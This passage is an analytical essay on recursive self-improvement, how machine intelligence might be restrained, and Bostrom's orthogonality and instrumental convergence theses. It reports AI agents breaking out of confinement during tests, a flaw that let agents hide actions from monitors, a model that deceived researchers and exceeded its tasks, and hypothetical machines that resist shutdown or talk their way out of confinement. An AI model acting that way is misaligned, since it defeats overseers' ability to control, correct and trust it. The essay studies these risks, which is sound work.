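Chalmers described a related process, the speed explosion, which he traced to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If processor speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the latest processors, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the third six months. The total time approaches four years. This amounts to p = 2 for speed. The designers only need to become faster, not more intelligent.

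Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the equation must fail before year four. One way to include a limit is to multiply the growth rate by (1 − I/K), where K is the highest physically possible intelligence. With p = 1.5 and K = 1,000, intelligence passes 500 just before year four and 900 about five weeks after it, then levels off near 1,000. The limit removes the mathematical singularity, but for people at level 1 the outcome would be almost the same.

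### Harder problems and diminishing returns

Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom reported in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement makes the next one harder, and p could be below 1.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputed the hypothesis that self-improving agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, giving diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt. He didn't claim to have shown that this is impossible. He argued that such an ambitious claim needs strong support for its assumptions about growth, and that its leading defenders had not provided it.

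Nick Bostrom suggested that "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might fall as systems improved. According to a summary of Thorstad's paper, its reply is that recalcitrance has been rising, because over fifty years each further improvement in hardware has brought a smaller gain in intelligence.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar objection in 2011. They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, and they called this the "complexity brake". Kurzweil replied that the human genome, once compressed, contains only about 50 million bytes, which limits how complicated the brain's basic design can be. Developers have since made great progress by training large networks on data, which did not require them to understand the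 brain first or settle that dispute. The brake may still apply to AI research itself, as the general argument from diminishing returns.

Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replied that small differences in ability can have large effects. He suggested that Alan Turing's advantage over an average person was the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. But Turing worked when the basic ideas of computing were still undiscovered, so the example doesn't show that a similar advantage would achieve as much in a mature field.

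A better reply is that diminishing returns affect only part of the self-improvement loop. When problems get harder, human research can keep pace by hiring more people, as the chip industry did for decades. If AI systems do the research, improving them also makes the research force larger or better. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked this out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by one per cent.

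In their basic model, better algorithms affect the rate of further discovery by changing how hard the next discovery is and by producing more capable AI, which helps to find it. Adding the two effects gives a total elasticity that plays the same role as p. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls as the technology improves. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is above 1, progress speeds up even without more researchers or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

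Suppose, for illustration, that the first effect is 0.4, which means severe diminishing returns. Suppose also that a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 2 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.2 per cent. The second effect is then 2 × 0.2, or 0.4, and the total is 0.8. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that 0.2 rises to 0.35, the total becomes 1.1 and growth now accelerates, even though discoveries are as hard to make as before.

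The dispute is also partly about how much progress would count as an intelligence explosion. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that technology will progress rapidly for a period once AI can contribute to AI research. That is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacked. The paper and Thorstad could both be right if AI research sped up for several years and then slowed before machines became orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

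### S-curves

The physicist Theodore Modis objected to the idea of a singularity, arguing that natural growth does not stay exponential. Populations, epidemics and sales of new products typically follow an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then flattens as it nears a ceiling. He thought forecasters such as Kurzweil had mistaken the lower half of an S-curve for an exponential.

He was right that exponential growth and an S-curve are easy to confuse. Adding a ceiling to the model with p = 1 turns the exponential into an S-curve. After four years, I reaches 7.4 with no ceiling, 7.3 with a ceiling of 1,000, and 6.9 with a ceiling of 100. No plausible measurement of intelligence could distinguish these values.

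The same confusion also weakens the objection, because early data cannot show where growth will stop any more than they can show that it will continue. An S-curve would prevent machines from leaving people far behind if it flattened just above the human level, but not if it flattened at a thousand times that level. Modis needs a separate reason to expect a low limit, and people who expect superintelligence need a reason to expect a high one. Their strongest argument is that human brains run on about twenty watts and have to fit through a birth canal, constraints that do not apply to a data centre.

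### Bottlenecks

AI research takes computing power and time as well as thought, because researchers test ideas by training models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs used the rest. Even a laboratory with a million brilliant automated researchers might be held back by a shortage of chips.

A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how much a bottleneck can cost. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, the whole job goes faster by

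1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If AI speeds up 80% of a job, even infinitely fast AI makes the whole job only five times faster, because the other fifth takes as long as before. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has run into this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that the company's human reviewers became the constraint as Claude produced more code.

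Bottlenecks can also turn an explosion into what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but once that process needs almost no computing power, total efficiency has only doubled, and the spurt ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

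Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, argued in elDiarioAR's *¿Puede la IA crearse a sí misma?* that a system cannot keep improving unless it can improve its training, expand its hardware and pass demanding tests in the real world.

One answer to the concern about bottlenecks is that companies can buy their way past many of them. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data used to produce still more capable AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their fuller model, though they expect it to work more slowly than the software loop. Electricity and capital could also limit it. Better researchers might also choose better experiments and so need fewer of them. It is important but still unknown how far researchers can substitute for computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu made the main attempt to estimate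 this in 2025, but their results were inconclusive.

### Many abilities instead of one intelligence

The equation treats intelligence as a single number, and many psychologists and philosophers doubt that any such number exists. A system can be superb at mathematics and poor at judging people. In a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ in a talk. Chalmers's published paper does define them, but by comparing amounts of intelligence, so anyone who rejects the single scale will not accept the definitions.

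Chalmers gave an answer that doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence. He argued that an explosion requires only one ability that amplifies itself, so that systems with more of it can create systems with still more. Programming might be such an ability. Other abilities would also explode to the extent that they increase with it, which he thought more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy.

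This answer preserves the argument but makes its conclusion less certain. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Progress in the narrow ones could accelerate while progress in the broad ones did not, perhaps because the broad ones need data that nobody has collected. Machines would then far surpass people at optimising code, and at other tasks where a computer can check the answer, long before they surpassed people in medicine or politics.

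The choice of scale also affects whether progress appears to accelerate. A rise from 1 to 1,000 on one scale is a rise from 0 to 3 on a logarithmic one, where exponential growth becomes a straight line. Chalmers acknowledged that an argument for an explosion on one measure will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure. When critics say progress is slowing and defenders say the same progress is accelerating, they may be using different scales. Progress that would reach infinity on a fixed date is an exception, because it would also reach infinity on a logarithmic scale.

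### Measuring the loop

Small versions of the loop already exist. In July 2026 the start-up Weco presented AIDE², in which one AI agent spent eight days rewriting the code of another. According to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), the result beat a version that human engineers had tuned for two years. The experiment produced seven successive improvements, which carried over to tasks the agent had not seen. But *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (虎嗅网, 2026) points out that nobody has shown the improved agent to be better at making the next improvement, which an explosion requires. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys the research and finds that systems have improved their own method of improvement only in limited settings, with no reliable acceleration.

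The leading companies measure how much AI is contributing to AI research inside their own laboratories. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. An increase in that share doesn't mean that research speeds up by the same amount, because Claude may be leading work that wasn't holding the research back.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurement, it had built an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defined this as a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities.

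OpenAI publishes an "RSI Index", named after recursive self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9 per cent on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 41.7 per cent. 虎嗅网 warns against reading the score as progress towards full recursive self-improvement, because OpenAI has not published all the tasks or their weights.

Shares and scores like these do not measure how much faster research is going. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said it thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic also said it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the company's estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

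Cunningham and colleagues used public data to ask whether the loop could sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their calculation multiplies three quantities, and the product must exceed 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration:

- The first is the return to research. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled, so the return is about 1.
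- The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, which they put at about 6.5 on their scale.
- The third, and the hardest to measure, is how much more productive research becomes when AI gains one point on the index.

The product reaches 1 only if the third quantity is at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. They used reports of how much AI helps engineers to estimate that this quantity had been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. That makes the product roughly 0.6, so the loop was not sustaining itself, although they thought it was getting stronger.

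The result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. Estimates in their survey range from 1.5 times a year for small models to ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If tenfold is right and research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the measured 9 per cent. However, inputs may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it cannot yet settle whether the loop is above or below the threshold.

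### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far came in November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of the company's staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark result behind this estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

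METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. People still ran the research, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own.

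The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR suggests this may be because the data understate Anthropic's earlier progress or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

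Outsiders cannot check the work fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defending the redactions. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

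Anthropic's private view in August had been closer to METR's than its public view was. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the Risk Report and said the true figure was plausibly higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the models Anthropic had in July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

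Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive. People often misjudge such effects, but the two figures are compatible under Amdahl's law, since a twelvefold speed-up on 55 per cent of the work would double the overall pace. Even infinite speed on the same 55 per cent would raise the overall figure only to about 2.2, so bigger claims about productivity would change little by themselves.

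A doubling in the pace of progress does not amount to an intelligence explosion. In the growth model, the percentage growth rate rises as machines improve if p is above 1, so the early stages of an explosion would look like a doubling. But a single useful tool could raise c once and leave p at 1 or below, in which case growth would be faster but would not keep accelerating. One year of faster progress is not enough to tell these two cases apart, especially since Anthropic was also expanding its staff and computing power. A second doubling with those inputs held steady would be much stronger evidence of an explosion. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

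### Forecasts

During 2026, forecasters have come to expect the automation of AI research sooner, and some have changed their minds within months. In May, Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. In November, Mowshowitz quoted Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. That curve, at least, must eventually level off, because a share of work cannot exceed 100 per cent.

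People at the AI companies expect it almost as soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* in May 2026 that he saw about a 30 per cent chance of an AI building its successor without human involvement by 2027, and roughly a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2028. Both companies benefit when investors believe such systems are close, though their staff also see evidence unavailable to outsiders.

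Even if those dates are right, an explosion might not follow, because AI could take over all AI research while p stayed below 1. Cunningham and colleagues note that this could happen if ideas become harder to find or a bottleneck weakens the loop.

Bentley dismissed as nonsense the idea that some AI will start producing ever better AIs by itself. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He reports that forecasters close to the subject have recently underestimated the acceleration. By his account, METR's own team had not expected it to be substantial, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Cunningham and colleagues want researchers to track the strength of the self-improvement loop directly and extrapolate when it might pass 1, and they do not rule out that this could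 happen soon.

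## What it means for a machine intelligence to be unconstrained

A machine intelligence is unconstrained if neither its own goals, nor the limits people set on it, nor law and institutions hold it back. The darkest scenario requires this as well as superhuman intelligence, because a machine far more intelligent than people might still do only what they allowed. Being unconstrained would not give the machine new powers. It would still need electricity and computer chips, and it would still have to obey the laws of physics.

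### Three kinds of restraint

A machine's goals restrain it when it does not want to do harm. Most people don't rob their neighbours even when nobody is watching, and a machine that cared about human welfare might not need guarding either. Only this restraint would still work on a machine able to defeat all the others, so it matters greatly whether a superintelligence's goals would match human ones. Good proposed a "Meta-Golden Rule", which Vinge paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would want your superiors to treat you. Vinge thought the idea wonderful, but found it hard to say what a superior mind would gain by following it.

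Confinement means the limits people place around a machine. They can cut its outside connections, require it to ask permission, monitor what it does or switch it off. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Turing's 1951 suggestion that people might keep thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing added that even then people should feel greatly humbled.

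Law, institutions and rivals can restrain a machine intelligence from outside. Law works mainly through people, because a court can fine a company but not a model. Rivals such as another company, a government or another AI system may be strong enough to resist the machine. Good (1962) wanted the world to eventually have only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. This plan would strengthen institutional control but remove rival machines, so if the single machine escaped that control, it would have no equal to oppose it.

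In the same passage, Good noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it. A machine's own goals could slow an intelligence explosion. Good treated this as a difficulty to overcome and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead.

A system can lack one kind of restraint and keep the others. An assistant with unmonitored access to a company's whole network is not confined, but its goals restrain it if it aims only to do what its users would approve of. A program with destructive aims on a sealed computer is restrained only by its confinement. A computer worm, which copies itself from one computer to another, lacks both restraints once its author loses track of it, but security companies still find and remove worms.

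Some disasters require only one restraint to fail. For example, a dictator who owned an obedient and well-guarded superintelligence might be unconstrained even though the machine was constrained. The worst case, in which a machine displaces humanity in pursuit of its own aims, can happen only if all three restraints fail.

Having three restraints is reassuring only if they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if a shared cause has a 5 per cent chance of defeating all three, the risk is at least 5 per cent, or fifty times as high. A machine with harmful goals could be such a cause, since it might try to escape confinement and evade the law. Competition between developers could be another.

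### Good's proviso

Good required the first ultraintelligent machine to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", so his means of confining the machine depended on its goals.

A docile machine's advice about how to control it could be useful later, because its docility may not last. If it redesigned itself or designed a successor, the new machine could have different goals, and people would then want the controls that the docile machine had described. This partly answers the objection that Good's proviso is circular because people hardly need such advice from a docile machine and cannot trust it from any other. People might also be able to check advice that they could not have worked out for themselves, as a student can follow a proof that only a great mathematician could have found, though this becomes harder as the machine's reasoning moves further beyond theirs. The proviso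 is also easier to meet because Good asked only that the machine be docile "enough" to answer this question honestly, not that it share every human value.

OpenAI tried something similar on a small scale in the autumn of 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how the company set teams of AI agents to test the restricted environments in which it trains its models. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. Current agents are useful for this, at least when people can confirm each flaw they report. Confirming that they have reported every flaw is harder, and would matter most with a superintelligence.

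### Drexler's hope and Vinge's replies

In Vinge's account, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and that they threatened the human status quo. But he thought people could confine the machines with physical barriers or built-in rules, then examine the results and use them safely without having to trust the machines. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution".

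Vinge argued that physically confining a machine intelligence would not work for long. He compared the machine to a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. If the masters spent a week considering a request, the prisoner would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years to plan what to do next. Vinge expected the prisoner eventually to offer "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

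He argues that the purpose of confinement weakens it. People confine the machine because they want to use its results, and any result they use affects the outside world. If nobody ever read its output, the machine would be secure, but nobody would have a reason to build it.

The weakness is greatest when people let the machine advise them on anything. They could instead accept only mathematical proofs that a simple program can check. A false proof would fail the check even if the machine had spent 19,000 years of thought on it, so the machine's speed would help it much less. Such a machine would be valuable, but it could not run a company or plan a military campaign, so its owners would have a strong incentive to let it do more. People could also use other fast machines as guards, but then they would have to trust those machines.

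Vinge compared the other half of Drexler's proposal to science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws for robots. He found the dream attractive because people would have willing servants with a thousand times their own abilities. But he thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would produce a device "clearly inferior to the unfettered versions", and that human competition would favour the more dangerous machines. Similarly, he wrote that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that passing laws against such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

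These arguments depend on three assumptions, each of which is open to dispute:

- Safety rules make a machine less capable. Customers, however, may regard a machine that exceeds its instructions as a worse product.
- Somebody else is able to build the machine without the rules. If only a few companies can do so, governments may be able to bind them all.
- People prefer the more capable machine to the safer one. Some customers, employees and investors may not.

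Vinge thought people could still influence the outcome because "we are the initiators", free to set the starting conditions. But he compared the task to nudging an avalanche and admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

### Competition and restraint in 2026

No company has a superhuman machine, so recent events test Vinge's claim only on weaker systems. If he was right, we would expect companies to abandon commitments that hold them back when their rivals are close, and any pauses to be too short for them to fall behind.

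Anthropic's decision in February 2026 fits Vinge's prediction about competition well. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge, and under its new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Several companies then failed to confine their AI agents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Meta in August and by Google in September, Google's after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *The Straits Times*.

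These failures didn't require a machine that thinks a million times faster than its guards. Meta blamed its own case on a "misconfiguration" during testing, so ordinary mistakes can defeat confinement long before Vinge's argument applies. The incidents are weaker evidence about competition, because four rivals could have had similar accidents within months either from hurrying or from inexperience with a new kind of system. Other restraints still worked, as when Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems a week before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

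OpenAI's response is evidence against a simple version of Vinge's claim. In September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. Later that month, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, reported finding further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

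OpenAI also canceled the October launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI said more mildly that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". The cancellation supports the idea that a poorly restrained model can be a worse product, since users who hand over their accounts and files need to know what it will do with them.

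On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company advertised it as better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. Safety concerns had delayed OpenAI by nearly two months, but it remained competitive. If the new model is both more capable and better at staying within its instructions, it is a counterexample to Vinge's assumption that restraint makes a machine inferior, but the benchmark doesn't measure how well the model stays within its instructions.

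Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It is moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delays as costly.

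The company's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose roughly 7 per cent when the market opened. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially as unconfirmed rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, but a large fall would have supported Vinge.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers an alternative to Vinge's view of competition. He accepts that commercial rivalry can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is the leading company, though he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Some safety researchers who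 have broken with Anthropic think the acceleration has been the larger effect, and argue that the company has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

Amodei also accepts part of Vinge's case. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one, but Anthropic will try waiting only 14 days on its own. One would expect this difference if competition limits how far a company will slow down alone.

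The same problem explains why people inside the industry have turned to governments. The AI Daily Brief (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI workers asking for government help in slowing development. A company that expects to lose ground by slowing down alone can consistently ask for a rule that slows everyone. Days earlier, OpenAI had also joined an industry letter, which Anthropic did not sign, urging the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. These aims can conflict, because a developer can no longer confine a model or switch it off after publishing it for anyone to run.

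### Promises and laws

The United States government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The White House was also considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

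The accord has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Auditors could expose a company that broke its commitments, but because the accord is voluntary, nobody could force the company to comply. Vinge's argument implies that some company will eventually decide that it is giving up too much by complying.

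Some jurisdictions have binding laws on AI development. The European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in the EU to assess and reduce serious risks, even if they are based outside it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. According to Lawfare, both state laws apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. That threshold covers today's leading developers but would miss a small newcomer.

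These laws show that Vinge was too pessimistic if he thought competition would prevent any legal restraint. But none of them forbids a company from building a more intelligent machine, so they don't test his claim that a ban would only give someone else the advantage.

For American companies, the feared rival is usually China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese developers can train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation) and can steal algorithms and models, so less capable American models would leave them less to copy. This argument holds only while the Chinese companies are behind and depend on copying. If they can make the next advance themselves, an American slowdown gives them time to catch up or overtake, as Vinge feared.

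The companies' promises will face a harder test in January 2027. In a roadmap published in October, Anthropic planned to have a policy on the pace of AI development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It must also decide that month whether its next model is safe enough to start training, with GPT-6.2 Astra already on sale.

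## Displacement by a superintelligence indifferent to people

A superintelligence could destroy humanity without wishing it any harm. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) illustrates this with a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, because its well-meaning programmers made a mistake in designing its goals. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

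Bostrom did not expect anybody to build this particular machine. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), making paperclips suits the example because nobody is likely to choose it as a goal and because it stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The machine is not hostile to people, but they use land and energy that could go into paperclips, and their bodies contain useful material. Yudkowsky wrote that such an AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025)).

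Humans have wiped out other species in much the same way. The baiji was a dolphin that lived only in China's Yangtze River. Fishing gear meant for other animals killed many baiji, ships hit others, and a 2006 survey found none. Chinese law protected the baiji, so people were not wholly indifferent to it, but they cared more about fish and transport.

As an argument about superintelligence, the reasoning runs:

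1. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, because intelligence does not by itself give an agent good aims.
2. For most final goals, it helps to stay in operation, to keep the same goal and to acquire resources.
3. Human welfare is a narrow target. Few goals would leave people well off if a superintelligence pursued them as far as it could, and developers cannot reliably instil one of those few.
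4. An agent far more capable than all its opponents gets its way.
5. Therefore, if somebody builds a superintelligence before solving the problem of its goals, it will probably push people aside or kill them, without malice.

The argument assumes that self-improvement or some other process has produced such a machine, and that the restraints people placed on it have failed.

### Intelligence and final goals

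A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing disease.

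One objection to this scenario is that intelligence brings moral insight, but a superintelligence might know what is good without wanting it. If there are moral truths, it should be good at discovering them, and Bostrom himself wrote in 2003 that it could surpass people in moral thinking to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. But a swindler who preys on lonely people often understands very well what they value. The philosopher David Hume held that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, moral knowledge would not be enough to change a machine's goals.

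Bostrom's thesis can hold even if Hume was wrong. If anyone who fully understood a moral truth would have to act on it, a machine might still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires and yet plan superbly. Bostrom borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at arranging his life around it.

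A machine without moral understanding would be just as dangerous whether or not it counted as a superintelligence. A critic could argue that it might not qualify, because a superintelligence by definition exceeds people in virtually all fields, including moral philosophy.

A more serious limitation is that the thesis only concerns what is possible. Bostrom noted that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build. *Arguing orthogonality published form* defends a narrower but more practical claim, that people able to build human-level AI could give it an extremely broad range of goals. Even this claim leaves open which goals developers will produce.

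### Different goals, similar means

A machine could be dangerous even if its only goal were to count grains of sand. Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), discussing Bostrom's paper, attributes the danger to "good tricks" of means-end reasoning, which a machine would discover whatever its goal and which are not benign.

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had described several of them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he applied this to a robot that plays chess. The robot would try to avoid being switched off, because it could then play no more games. It would also break into other machines to copy itself and would steal resources, behaving "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

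Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. If a machine tried to keep its final goals unchanged, an early mistake in them would be hard to correct. The paperclip machine would have a reason to stop people from changing its goal to making staples, because it would then make fewer paperclips. The same tendency would help people if the developers got the goal right the first time, since a machine designed to care about people would try to keep that goal.

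Modest goals are not necessarily safer. Bostrom considered a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. It could keep using more resources to check, with a smaller benefit each time. If checking takes nothing it values, and it has no better way to raise its chance of success, it never has a reason to stop. Designers could avoid this by building a machine that stops once it is 99 per cent sure, but they would have to think of it beforehand.

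Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, rejects the prediction that machines would seek power. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they evolved as social animals, and that machines did not evolve this way. More recently, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he has called the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and described centralised human control of AI as the biggest danger.

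The argument does not depend on machines having a lust for power, which LeCun is probably right to say they need not inherit. Bostrom pointed out that hardly anybody has a drive to fill in tax returns, but most people do so to avoid trouble with their other plans. Similarly, the chess robot could resist being switched off without fearing death.

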